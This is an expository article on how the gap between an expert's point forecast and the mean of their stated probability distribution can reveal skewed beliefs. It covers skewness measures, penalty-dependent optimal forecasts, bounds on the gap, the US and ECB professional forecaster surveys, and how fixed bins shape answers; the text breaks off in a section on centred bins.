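# Inferring skewed beliefs from point forecasts and stated probability distributions

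## Point forecasts, stated distributions and skew

Central banks and researchers regularly ask experts to forecast quantities such as next year's economic growth or inflation. They usually ask for a single number, the point forecast. In a few surveys, they also ask the same person to spread 100% of probability over a set of possible outcomes. Sometimes the two answers don't match. An expert might forecast growth of 2.5% while giving probabilities that imply average growth of 1.9%.

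This expert may well think that growth could fall further below 2.5% than it could rise above it. The 2.5% would then be the forecast for a year in which nothing goes wrong, while the lower average would include the chance of a recession. The two numbers alone do not establish this, because several other forecasting habits produce the same pattern. The pattern is also not universal. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) found that most point forecasts are close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution.

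The gap is a forecaster's point forecast minus the mean of their stated distribution. Here it is 0.6 percentage points.

### The terms, on one example

Suppose the expert gave these (invented) probabilities for next year's growth:

| Growth | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| −2% to −1% | 5% | 5% |
| −1% to 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 0% to 1% | 10% | 20% |
| 1% to 2% | 20% | 40% |
| 2% to 3% | 45% | 85% |
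| 3% to 4% | 15% | 100% |

Probabilities over fixed intervals like these form a histogram, and each interval is a bin. Real questionnaires also have an open bin at each end, such as "below −12%", with no outer limit.

A forecaster can also state a distribution through percentiles. The 10th percentile (P10) is the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. In the table, P10 is 0% because the two lowest bins together hold 10% of the probability. P90 falls inside the top bin, at about 3.3% if the probability is spread evenly within each bin.

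The mean is the average outcome, weighted by probability. To get it from a histogram, multiply the midpoint of each bin by its probability and add up:

0.05 × (−1.5) + 0.05 × (−0.5) + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.45 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 3.5 = 1.9

The median, or P50, is the value that growth is equally likely to be above or below, here about 2.2%. The mode is the most likely value. A histogram shows only which bin the mode falls in, here 2% to 3%, with a midpoint of 2.5%.

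So this expert could defensibly answer 1.9%, 2.2% or 2.5% when asked what growth will be. Questionnaires rarely specify which one to give. In *Surveys of Professionals*, a review of the field, Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) point out that a point forecast may be a mean, a median, a mode or something else, and that the choice may differ between respondents. In 2008, 2013 and 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked members of its own panel which they reported. Most respondents at first said the mean, but the median and the mode became more common over time. No comparable information exists for the main American survey.

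### Two measures of skew

A distribution has lower skew if its longer tail is on the low side, and upper skew if it is on the high side. The example has lower skew because the most likely bin is 2% to 3%, and the possible outcomes extend four percentage points below that bin but only one above. The mean (1.9%) is below the median (2.2%), which is below the mode (2.5%). Distributions with lower skew usually have this order, although oddly shaped ones can differ. Economists often speak of the balance of risks instead of skew, and would say that this expert sees risks to the downside.

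The third-moment coefficient is the textbook measure of skew:

skewness = Σ pₖ (mₖ − μ)³ / σ³

Here pₖ is the probability of bin k, mₖ its midpoint, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation, which is the square root of Σ pₖ (mₖ − μ)². Cubing the deviations keeps their signs and gives large ones much more weight. The coefficient is zero for a symmetric distribution because deviations on the two sides cancel. In the example, the probability-weighted sum of cubed deviations is −2.23 and σ is 1.28, so the coefficient is −1.06. The lowest bin holds 5% of the probability but contributes −1.97 of the −2.23.

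The percentile measure uses only three points of the distribution:

(P90 + P10 − 2 × P50) / (P90 − P10)

This measure takes the distance from the median to P90, subtracts the distance from P10 to the median, and divides the result by the distance from P10 to P90. It always lies between −1 and 1. In the example, the median is 1.1 points below P90 and 2.2 points above P10, so the measure is (1.1 − 2.2) / 3.3, or −0.33.

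The third-moment coefficient can change while the percentile measure stays the same. Suppose the 5% probability that the expert placed between −2% and −1% were instead between −6% and −5%, a severe recession rather than a mild one. P10, P50 and P90 would not change, so the percentile measure would still be −0.33. The mean would drop to 1.7%, and the third-moment coefficient would go from −1.06 to −2.5.

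That sensitivity is useful if the expert thought hard about the 5%, because the third-moment coefficient then captures information that the percentile measure discards, but if the expert wrote 5% because it is a round number, the coefficient mostly magnifies the rounding. Open bins make the problem worse, since an analyst must decide where they end before calculating any moment. The usual fix is to make the open bin as wide as an interior bin or twice as wide, which Clements and colleagues describe as ad hoc. The percentile measure avoids this problem as long as neither open bin holds more than 10% of the probability. It seems sensible to compute both measures and to be wary of any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

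### The two main surveys

Most of what economists know about gaps between point forecasts and stated distributions comes from two surveys that have collected both for decades and publish the individual responses.

The older survey is the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (US SPF), the oldest quarterly survey of macroeconomic forecasts in the United States. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, a regional bank in the US central banking system, took it over in 1990. Since then the panel has averaged about 40 forecasters, though 32 took part in the third quarter of 2026. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) thanks economists at Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo, Oxford Economics, the University of Michigan and the Plastics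 Industry Association, among others.

Each round follows the government's first estimate of GDP for the previous quarter. In early 2018, according to Croushore and Stark, two economists who have worked on the survey, the government published its estimate on January 26, panelists had about a week to reply, and the results came out on February 9. Panelists give point forecasts for the current quarter and the next four, and for the current year and at least one more. For GDP they enter a level, and the growth rate is calculated from it.

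The survey has included probability questions since its first round, in the fourth quarter of 1968. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Documentation* (2021), the early questions covered inflation and the growth of nominal output, which includes price rises. Questions about real output, which excludes price rises, began in the third quarter of 1981, so the data for studying gaps in real growth forecasts start then. The survey added probability questions about two measures of core inflation in 2007 and about unemployment in 2009.

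The bins have also changed. The growth question had six in 1981, ten from 1992 and eleven from 2009. In the second quarter of 2020, during the pandemic, the Philadelphia Fed extended their range, with a bottom bin of "below −12%" and a top bin of "16% or more". The bins are now narrow in the middle (1.5% to 2.4%, for instance) and wide further out. One bin covers −3.0% to −0.1%, so a forecaster who fears a stagnant year and another who fears a serious recession may fill in identical histograms.

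The Philadelphia Fed releases individual answers under identification numbers, so researchers can follow one forecaster from round to round. Tracking forecasters before 1990 requires some care because the same number may have passed from one person to another.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has run its Survey of Professional Forecasters (ECB SPF) since the first quarter of 1999, collecting both point forecasts and probabilities. Every January, April, July and October, it asks about consumer price inflation, real GDP growth and unemployment. Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues, in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, report an average of 58 respondents per round, all located in Europe. Financial institutions made up about half of the panel in the early years and now make up 60% to 65%.

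The European survey is in some ways better for studying gaps between point forecasts and stated distributions. Respondents give both for the current calendar year, the next two and one later year, and also for rolling dates one and two years ahead. The rolling dates are useful because the forecast horizon is the same in every round. In the US SPF, the probability questions concern calendar years, so a forecaster answering in November knows far more about the current year than one answering in February.

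Forecasters may produce their point forecasts and probability distributions in different ways. In a special questionnaire in 2023, most ECB respondents said that their short- and medium-term point forecasts for inflation and growth came from a model adjusted by judgement. Their probability distributions came mostly from judgement alone, at every horizon. A gap between the two could therefore arise simply because the point forecast came partly from a model and the distribution did not.

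The ECB nonetheless treats the gap as informative. Its balance-of-risks indicator is the gap with its sign reversed, the mean of each respondent's distribution minus the point forecast, so a positive value signals upside risk. The ECB counts differences of up to 0.05 percentage points as balanced. In July 2026 it also asked its panel directly about the risks to their inflation forecasts. For 2026, 43% saw upside risks and 40% saw balanced ones; for 2031, 92% saw balanced risks. ECB (2026) describes these replies as largely consistent with the indicator. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison uses shares of the whole panel, which could match even if many respondents' direct answers contradicted their own forecasts.

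### Why the difference matters

A point forecast alone does not show tail risk. In the third quarter of 2026, the median forecast in the US SPF was for real GDP to grow at an annual rate of 2.1% in the second quarter of 2027. The panel's average probability that GDP would fall in that quarter was 22%.

Changes in the median forecast over time can mislead in the same way. Between the second and third rounds of 2026, the median forecast for third-quarter growth rose from 2.2% to 2.5%, which looks modest, but the average probability of a contraction in that quarter fell from 25.1% to 13.3%. Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, summarized the next round as continued growth with a low probability of negative growth. The median forecast alone can't support the second part of that summary.

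Point forecasts also misrepresent which experts disagree. Suppose two experts both hold the distribution in the table above, but one reports the mode, 2.5%, and the other the mean, 1.9%. Users will attribute the 0.6-point difference to different views of the economy, although the experts' views are identical. Users can just as easily miss a real disagreement. If a third expert also forecasts 2.5% but spreads the probability evenly between 1.5% and 3.5%, that expert appears to agree with the first, even though the first sees a 10% chance that the economy will shrink and the third sees none.

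Economists commonly measure disagreement by the spread of point forecasts, and when they lack stated probabilities they often use that spread as a proxy for uncertainty. The studies that Clements and colleagues review give mixed support for this practice in the United States and little in the euro area.

Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, argues that the same cautions apply to point predictions of any uncertain event, which would include those that surveys now ask experts to make about the effects of AI.

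### Other explanations for a gap

Skewed beliefs are one explanation for why the expert's point forecast is 2.5% while their stated distribution has a mean of 1.9%. There are at least four others, and some can be true at the same time.

- The expert may have reported the median or the mode, so that the size of the gap depends on the choice of statistic as well as on the shape of the distribution.
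- Forecasting too low may cost the expert more than forecasting too high, in which case it pays to shade the number upwards even if the expert's beliefs are perfectly symmetric.
- The expert may have made a reporting error, for example by rounding one of the answers or by updating the point forecast and leaving last quarter's probabilities in place.
- The stated distribution may be unreliable, because someone unused to filling in histograms can easily write down a tail that they do not really believe in.

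## What a point forecast above the mean implies about beliefs

If skewed beliefs explain a point forecast above the mean, the longer tail is normally on the low side. This is easy to get backwards because a high forecast looks like optimism. The inference assumes that the expert reported something other than the mean, which can be sensible.

### Three penalties, three best answers

Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance of 2.5% growth and a 20% chance of −1%. The mean is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.8%, a figure that the expert is sure growth will not hit. The median and the mode are both 2.5%. Which number makes the better forecast depends on what errors cost:

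| Penalty | Expected penalty for 1.8% | Expected penalty for 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| Absolute error | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| 1 for a miss of more than 0.25 points, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The mean wins under squared error and loses under the other two penalties. This is not peculiar to the example. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of a forecast x is

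E(x − Y)² = σ² + (x − μ)²

where Y is the outcome and E denotes the probability-weighted average. The forecaster can't do anything about σ². The second term is zero only when x equals the mean.

Under absolute error, raising the forecast by a small amount increases the error by the same amount if the outcome is below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount if the outcome is above. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, so the best forecast is the median. How far the outcomes are from the median doesn't matter, so if the recession in the example were −10% instead of −1%, the best forecast would still be 2.5%.

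The third penalty counts a forecast as a hit if it falls within a set tolerance of the outcome, and as a miss otherwise. The best forecast is the midpoint of the interval that holds the most probability, among all intervals of the width the tolerance allows. This midpoint approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks to zero. Textbooks often pair this penalty with the mode itself, which Gneiting (2009) points out in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* is only approximately right.

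The tolerance can substantially change the gap between the point forecast and the mean. The six-bin distribution introduced earlier has a mean of 1.9%. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, an expert who counts anything within half a point as a hit should forecast 2.5%, because the interval from 2% to 3% holds 45% of the probability. An expert who counts anything within a full point should forecast 2.0%, because the interval from 1% to 3% holds 65%, more than any other interval of that width. The first forecast is 0.6 points above the mean and the second is 0.1 points above it, even though the two experts have identical beliefs and nearly identical ideas of a good forecast.

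### Gneiting's argument

A survey that asks only what growth will be leaves respondents to guess how errors will be penalized. Gneiting argues that this isn't a meaningful task, and that it isn't meaningful to evaluate the answers afterwards with an arbitrary error measure.

A simulation by Gneiting shows how badly the usual practice can go wrong. Three imaginary forecasters predicted 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset. The statistician knew the process behind the values and always forecast the true mean for the next day, the optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides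 each miss by the forecast.

The statistician lost on absolute error by reporting the mean, which was the wrong number under that penalty because the values had strong upper skew, with a median less than half the mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median scored 0.86 and beat all three.

Gneiting recommends that the evaluator either disclose the penalty or name the statistic before the forecaster answers. A forecaster who knows the penalty can work out the best number to report. If the evaluator asks for the mean instead, the forecaster can report it, provided that the evaluator then uses a penalty under which the mean is the best answer, such as squared error.

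Without either instruction, respondents may apply the error measure they use at work. In three surveys of businesses from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error to evaluate forecasts, and only 6% to 10% used squared error. Absolute percentage error is the absolute error divided by the outcome. For a quantity that is always positive, this error is at most 100% when the forecast is too low but has no upper limit when the forecast is too high. The forecast that minimizes the expected error is therefore below the median, and sometimes far below it.

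Could an analyst work out the penalty from a forecaster's track record? Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, argue that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot reveal it, because many different penalties lead to the same best answer. For example, take any convex function φ (one whose graph curves upwards) with slope φ′. The penalty

L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

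makes the mean the best forecast x of an outcome y. Squared error is the case φ(x) = x².

Identifying which statistic the forecaster reports is more realistic. An analyst can tell the mean from the median if the forecaster's beliefs are skewed, but not if they are always symmetric, because the two are then equal. The forecaster may not always report the same statistic, however. Schmidt and colleagues applied their method to the Federal Reserve staff's growth forecasts for one quarter ahead. The forecasts were best described as a quantile (a percentile) or a related statistic whose level changed with conditions, and they tended to be exaggerated when the staff anticipated extreme outcomes. If the gap between the point forecast and the mean widens from one quarter to the next, the cause could therefore be a change in what the forecaster reports, with no change in skew.

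### Which way the skew runs

In the example above, an expert who reports the median or the mode gives a forecast of 2.5%, which is 0.7 percentage points above the mean of 1.8%, and the longer tail is on the low side. If the 20% chance of −1% were instead a 20% chance of 7%, the median and mode would still be 2.5%, but the mean would rise to 3.4%. The same forecast would then be 0.9 percentage points below the mean, with the longer tail on the high side.

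In both cases, the tail moved the mean but not the reported number. A point forecast above the mean therefore goes with lower skew, and one below the mean with upper skew. The ECB's balance-of-risks indicator uses the same logic with the sign reversed.

There is a more exact way to put this, which holds for any point forecast x and any distribution:

x − μ = (expected shortfall below x) − (expected overshoot above x)

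The expected shortfall is the sum, over all outcomes below x, of each outcome's distance from x times its probability, and the expected overshoot is the same sum for outcomes above x. In the recession example, the shortfall is 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 and the overshoot is zero. A positive gap always means that, according to the stated distribution, the outcome will on average fall short of the point forecast. Inferring a long lower tail from this requires further assumptions.

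The gap between a point forecast and the mean indicates skew only if the forecaster reported the median or the mode, or something close to them. An expert who reports the mean has a gap of zero however skewed the beliefs are, so a zero gap is poor evidence of symmetric beliefs. Engelberg, Manski and Williams found that most point forecasts lie near the centre of the forecaster's distribution, but those distributions could still be quite skewed.

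The stated distribution must also be the one that the forecaster believes, which rules out probabilities left over from last quarter.

Even when both conditions hold, the size of the gap depends heavily on which statistic the forecaster chose. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts give a convenient shape for showing this. As Gneiting explains in *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, the Bank joins the halves of two bell curves at the mode, and each half can have its own width. With widths σ₁ below the mode and σ₂ above it, the mean minus the mode is

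√(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

or about 0.8 times the difference in widths. If the lower half has a width of 2 points and the upper half a width of 1 (invented numbers), the mean is 0.80 points below the mode and the median is 0.64 points below it. An expert who reports the mode then has a gap of 0.80, and one who reports the median has a gap of only 0.16. Ranking the two by their gaps would suggest that the first sees about five times as much downside risk, although their beliefs are the same.

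### When the usual order fails

The direction rule assumes that a long lower tail puts the mean below the median and the median below the mode. This order and its mirror image for upper skew don't always hold, although many textbooks teach them as if they did. An ordinary counterexample in von Hippel (2005) comes from the 2002 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households, which asked how many people over 18 lived in the respondent's home. The answers have a long upper tail because a few homes contain many adults, yet their mean is below their median.

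This is because 38% of the answers were below the median, 49% were exactly at it, and only 13% were above it, but those above it extended further from it. The third-moment coefficient depends mainly on how far the answers extend on each side, whereas the mean is relatively more sensitive to how many answers are on each side.

A growth forecast can have the same form. Suppose an expert sees a 40% chance of 1% growth, a 52% chance of 2% and an 8% chance of a 5% boom. The median and the mode are both 2%, and the mean is 1.84%. If the expert reports the median or the mode, the point forecast is 0.16 percentage points above the mean, which indicates lower skew under the direction rule. Yet the third-moment coefficient is +2.0, which is strong upper skew, because of the small chance of a boom.

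The percentile measure has the opposite sign for this distribution. P10 is 1% and both P50 and P90 are 2%, so the measure is −1, its lowest possible value. The 8% chance of a boom lies beyond P90 and so doesn't affect it. Whether this expert's beliefs have "lower skew" depends on whether one cares about the fairly likely moderate disappointment or the unlikely boom. The shortfall below 2% is 0.40 points and the overshoot is 0.24, and reporting these two figures avoids the argument over what "lower skew" means.

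Failures of this kind are common when outcomes are discrete or grouped into bins. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, has a long upper tail, but its mean is below its median for more than 30% of the parameter values that von Hippel examined. Survey histograms group outcomes into bins, and *The Relationship Between the Mean, Median, and Mode with Grouped Data* (2016) warns that the order fails especially with grouped data.

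Smooth distributions with one peak follow the order much more reliably. Von Hippel lists several standard families in which it always holds, and his smooth counterexamples either violate it very slightly or are rather contrived. *Convex transform order of Beta distributions with some consequences* (2020) proves that the order holds for the beta distribution, a flexible curve over a bounded range, as long as it has a single peak. An analyst who replaces a histogram with a one-peaked beta curve therefore assumes that the order holds, so the fitted curve cannot reveal a forecaster for whom it does not.

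Some statisticians define skew more strictly, by comparing the weight of the two tails at every distance from the median. The order always holds under that definition, but it excludes many distributions, including, as von Hippel notes, all of his counterexamples. It seems simpler to calculate the mean, median and modal bin of each histogram and compare them.

### How large a gap skew can produce

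Skew can separate the median from the mean only so far. For any distribution whatever, the distance is at most one standard deviation. Maruyama (2023), in *A sharper bound of the Hotelling-Solomons inequality*, gives a short proof, which for a median m reads

|m − μ| ≤ E|Y − m| ≤ E|Y − μ| ≤ σ

The first step holds because the absolute value of the average deviation cannot exceed the average of the absolute deviations. The second holds because the median minimises expected absolute error, as shown above. The third holds because the average absolute deviation never exceeds the standard deviation.

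If the distribution has one peak, the limit for someone who reports the median falls to √0.6, or about 0.77 standard deviations. This follows from a formula in *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (Zhao, Balakrishnan and Yin, 2024) for the highest value that any given percentile can take. The paper also describes the distribution that reaches this limit. For a growth forecast, an expert could reach it by putting half of the probability on exactly 2.5% and spreading the other half evenly from −1.5% to 2.5%. The mean is then 1.5% and the standard deviation is 1.29 points, so a forecast of 2.5% is 1.0 point above the mean.

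The mode can be further away, up to √3 or about 1.73 standard deviations in a one-peaked distribution. Sharma, Bhandari and Saini (2013), in *On Lower bounds for variance and moments of unimodal distributions*, prove this with elementary calculus and credit the result to Johnson and Rogers (1951). There is also a quick route. Every one-peaked distribution with mode M is a mixture of flat distributions that each have one end at M. That allows us to write the outcome as Y = M + UZ, where U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and Z is a separate random quantity that sets the length and direction of the flat piece. Then:

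- The mean of U is 1/2, so μ − M = E(Z)/2.
- The mean of U² is 1/3, so E(Y − M)² = E(Z²)/3. This is at least E(Z)²/3, which equals 4(μ − M)²/3.
- Subtracting (μ − M)² from both sides leaves σ² ≥ (μ − M)²/3, which is the limit.

Among forecasters who report the mode, a large gap between the point forecast and the mean can come from a vague distribution as easily as from a lopsided one. For example, an expert might spread probability almost evenly between −1.5% and 2.5%, with a very slight tilt towards the top. The mode is then 2.5% and the mean is about 0.5%. The gap of 2.0 points is close to the largest possible for that standard deviation, but the distribution is nearly flat and has almost no skew on either measure.

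In the six-bin example, the standard deviation is 1.28, so the limits are about 1.0 point for the median and 2.2 points for the mode. If another expert had the same standard deviation, a one-peaked distribution and a gap of 1.5 points, that expert's point forecast could not be the median. A gap of 2.5 points would also rule out the mode. Skew alone could not explain a gap that large, and the analyst would have to look for another cause, such as an outdated answer or an expert who considers errors in one direction worse than errors in the other.

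The limits are most useful when only the mean and standard deviation of the stated distribution are available. An analyst who has the whole histogram can apply a stricter test by checking whether the point forecast is near the histogram's median or modal bin. The limits are also weaker if the distribution has a second peak. The median must still be within one standard deviation of the mean, but the mode can be almost anywhere, because a narrow spike of probability can move it a long way while hardly changing the mean.

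### What the gap adds when the skew is already visible

If an expert has filled in a histogram, the analyst can calculate its skew directly and may not need to infer it from the gap between the point forecast and the mean.

One use of comparing a point forecast with the same person's histogram is to identify whether the forecast is the histogram's mean, its median or the middle of its modal bin. A single match is weak evidence, because forecasters round their answers and the three statistics can be close together (0.3 points apart in the six-bin example). Repeated matches with the median, over several rounds in which the three statistics differ, are decent evidence that the person reports the median. Unlike the method of Schmidt and colleagues, this comparison does not require outcomes, but it does require skewed histograms, because the three statistics are equal in a symmetric histogram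 with one peak.

The gap may also reflect tail probability that the bins are too wide to show. Suppose an expert puts 10% in the US SPF's wide growth bin from −3.0% to −0.1%, and the analyst calculates the mean by placing that 10% at the midpoint, about −1.5%. If the expert has in mind a recession close to −3%, the true mean is almost 0.15 points lower than the analyst's figure. If the expert then reports the true mean as the point forecast, the analyst will find a negative gap.

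If an expert reports the mean, a point forecast below the calculated mean suggests a deeper lower tail than the bin midpoints imply. If the expert reports the median or the mode, the hidden tail doesn't change the point forecast, and the calculated gap between the forecast and the mean is too small. The analyst therefore needs some idea of which statistic the expert reports before treating a gap as a sign of hidden risk. A 10% probability in a closed bin 3 points wide can shift the mean by at most 0.15 points in either direction, but the shift from an open bin has no such limit.

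The table below combines the two pieces of evidence for a one-peaked stated distribution. "Near zero" means too small to distinguish from rounding.

| Gap | Lower skew in the stated distribution | Little or no skew | Upper skew in the stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (point above mean) | The usual result of reporting the median or mode; both answers indicate downside risk | Skew is not the explanation; possible causes are a nearly flat distribution with its mode near the top, unequal costs of error, or an outdated answer | Opposite to the usual pattern; check for a short, heavy lower side, then for unequal costs of error, an outdated answer, or a mean reporter with a concealed upper tail |
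| Near zero | The forecaster probably reports the mean; the downside risk is in the distribution only | Mean, median and mode nearly coincide, so the statistic remains unknown | The forecaster probably reports the mean; the upside risk is in the distribution only |
| Negative (point below mean) | Opposite to the usual pattern; check for a short, heavy upper side, then for unequal costs of error, an outdated answer, or a mean reporter with a concealed lower tail | Skew is not the explanation; possible causes are a nearly flat distribution with its mode near the bottom, unequal costs of error, or an outdated answer | The usual result of reporting the median or mode; both answers indicate upside risk |

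## Asking for a point forecast and a distribution that can be compared

An analyst who finds a gap between a point forecast and the stated distribution often can't tell which statistic the forecaster reported, or whether the two answers describe the same thing. A survey designer can remove much of this ambiguity before anyone answers.

### Naming the statistic

The ECB doesn't tell its panel which statistic to give as a point forecast. In its 2023 special questionnaire, which 41 institutions answered, 46% said their point forecasts referred to the mean of their reported distribution, 23% said the mode and 20% the median. In 2008, 75% said the mean.

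A shift like this can change the panel's average gap without any change in beliefs. Suppose every member held the six-bin distribution from the earlier example, in which the mode is 0.6 points above the mean and the median is 0.3 points above it. The average gap would have been at most 0.15 points in 2008 and roughly 0.2 in 2023. The increase is small, but the ECB counts anything over 0.05 as a sign of unbalanced risks.

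Forecasters may also be wrong about which statistic they report. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, inferred the statistic from forecasts and outcomes instead. The New York Fed asks households "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?" Nearly 4,000 answers were compatible with rational forecasts of the mode, but not of the mean or the median. The Federal Reserve staff's growth forecasts, which rely on econometric models, were compatible only with the mean. The test covers only these three statistics and mixtures of them, so it doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues' finding that the staff's forecasts resemble a percentile whose level changes.

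In a laboratory, the experimenter can show everyone the same distribution, so nobody has to guess at participants' beliefs. Kröger and Pierrot (2019), in *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, did this with several distributions and asked participants for their best guess of the next random draw. Most forecasts were close to the mean, the median or the mode, and the mode was by far the most popular. Almost 60% of forecasts fitted a numerical value such as the mean or the mode, and only 5% fitted a percentile. Few people seem to look for the median, the point with half of the probability on each side, unless asked.

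A second experiment, which Kröger and Pierrot (2019) describe in *Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions*, tested four wordings:

- With "a guess" of the next draw, the usual survey wording, most answers were near the mode.
- With one guess as close as possible to the next six draws, more people gave the mean or the median, but most answers were still near the mode.
- When the question asked for the mean of the next six draws, answers moved towards the mean.
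- When it asked for their median, answers moved towards the median.

Participants who were better with numbers, or who had more practice, adjusted their answers more precisely when the question named a statistic. Numeracy made no difference when they were asked simply for a guess. People who can work out a mean therefore also guess the mode, and a panel of experts may well do the same.

The median seems the best compromise for the point forecast, and a question can describe it in plain words as the growth rate that is equally likely to turn out too high or too low. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment by Peterson and Miller whose participants, when suitably paid, predicted the mode and the median accurately but struggled with the mean. Asking for the mean would also leave no gap to study between the point forecast and the mean of the stated distribution, while asking for the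 mode could leave a large gap even without any skew.

Those who run an established survey may prefer to keep its vague question, because answers to a new wording would not be comparable with earlier ones. They can still ask respondents what their point forecasts represent, ideally in every round rather than every five years, as the ECB does.

### Matching the quantity, the period and the assumptions

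US SPF forecasters enter GDP as a level but give probabilities for growth rates, so the analyst must convert the levels to growth, and the result depends on which base level the analyst uses. Suppose a forecaster enters 102.5 for next year, thinking of this year's level as 100, and gives a distribution with a mean of 2.5%. If the analyst divides by a revised official level of 100.4, the point forecast becomes 2.1%, which is 0.4 points below the mean even though the forecaster's two answers agree. Dividing by the forecaster's own figure for this year avoids this problem, but asking for growth in both questions is simpler.

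The period needs the same care, because "growth next year" has at least two common meanings. If GDP is flat throughout this year and then rises by 1% in every quarter of next year, its average level next year is 2.5% higher than this year's, but its level in the fourth quarter is 4.1% higher than a year earlier. If an expert uses one definition for the point forecast and the other for the probabilities, the two answers will differ by about 1.5 points, in one direction or the other, even if the expert's beliefs are not skewed.

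A mismatch in assumptions is harder to spot. Many forecasters publish a baseline, which is conditional on no major shock, whereas the probabilities usually cover everything that might happen. Suppose an expert expects 2.5% growth without a shock and sees a 10% chance of a shock that would reduce growth to −1.5%. The mean is 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 2.1%, so the gap between the baseline and the mean is 0.4 points, which is the probability of the shock times the resulting fall in growth. The gap reflects downside risk here, but it would be zero if the baseline left out both a crash and an equally large and likely boom.

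Less dramatic assumptions can have the same effect. In the ECB's special survey, 56% of respondents based their oil price assumptions on futures prices. Respondents estimated that a permanent 10% rise in the oil price would significantly affect their inflation and growth forecasts for two years. A forecaster who privately expects oil to cost more than futures prices imply might allow for this in the probabilities but not in the point forecast.

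Respondents' point forecasts and distributions may reflect different views of the economy. More than 60% of respondents determined their point forecasts for growth and unemployment jointly, but only 40% did so for their distributions. Survey designers should explicitly tell respondents that both answers must allow for every possible outcome, including those outside the baseline.

### How fixed bins affect the answers

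Fixed bins are the standard format because everyone gets the same question and the answers are easy to average. The bins also strongly influence the answers, at least among households.

Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, asked 1,301 Americans for the probabilities of different inflation rates over the next 12 months. This was in December 2021, when inflation was about 7%. One group saw the ten bins of the New York Fed's household survey, which are centred on zero. Twelve other groups of about 100 people each saw a version that the researchers had moved, stretched, squeezed or divided differently. Some of the results were:

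| Layout | Range of the closed bins | Average mean | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −12% to 12% | 5.56% | 3.08 |
| Moved down by 12 points | −24% to 0% | −0.32% | 3.78 |
| Moved down by 4 points | −16% to 8% | 4.31% | 3.30 |
| Moved up by 4 points | −8% to 16% | 6.59% | 3.38 |
| Moved up by 12 points | 0% to 24% | 8.15% | 3.54 |
| Half as wide | −6% to 6% | 4.55% | 1.84 |
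| Twice as wide | −24% to 24% | 6.23% | 6.08 |

Moving the bins by 4 points moved the average mean of the stated distributions by about 1 point in the same direction. The point forecasts, which respondents gave afterwards, did not differ significantly between the layouts. With only 100 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect on the point forecasts, but most of the shift in the stated means must have changed the gap between them and the point forecasts.

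The figure of −0.32% is partly an artefact. All the closed bins in that layout were below zero, so anyone who expected 7% inflation had to use the open bin for rates above zero. The researchers assumed that an open bin is twice as wide as its neighbour, so this one ended at 8% and had a midpoint of only 4%. But respondents also answered differently, giving deflation an average probability of 36%, against 9% with the standard layout. That comparison doesn't depend on where the open bin ends.

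Doubling the bin width roughly doubled the standard deviation because respondents used about six of the ten bins, however wide the bins were. Becker and colleagues cite evidence that professional forecasters behave similarly, using only slightly more bins after a survey halved the widths.

Respondents also tend to assign more probability to a range when it is divided into more bins. Splitting the bins between −2% and 2% into smaller ones raised the average probability assigned to that range from 13% to 20%. Merging bins between −8% and 8% reduced the probability assigned to that range from 68% to 59%.

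Two of the layouts had very similar effects on about 4,100 German households in June 2022. The American data showed little evidence that education, financial literacy or knowledge of the Federal Reserve's inflation target protected people from these effects. Experts may well be affected too, especially when the quantity is unfamiliar.

A scale centred well below what people expect is the worst case for studying skew. It leads some people to put probability on low outcomes they would not otherwise have considered, which pulls the mean of their stated distribution below their point forecast, as skewed beliefs would.

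Policymakers have faced this problem. By early 2025, the New York Fed's survey showed low and stable inflation expectations, while the University of Michigan's showed high ones. Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2025), in *What's happening with inflation expectations?*, blame this difference on the New York Fed's methods, including its use of fixed-bin answers. When they used point forecasts instead, took means rather than medians, and kept only first-time respondents, the New York Fed data also showed expected inflation of 5% to 6%. Since they changed all three, the bins explain only part of the difference.

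### Centred bins and percentiles

One remedy is to centre the bins on each respondent's point forecast, and another is to drop the bins and ask for percentiles. Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025), in *A choice-based approach to the measurement of inflation expectations*, compared both remedies against bins centred on zero in a survey of 811 people in the United Kingdom in September 2023.

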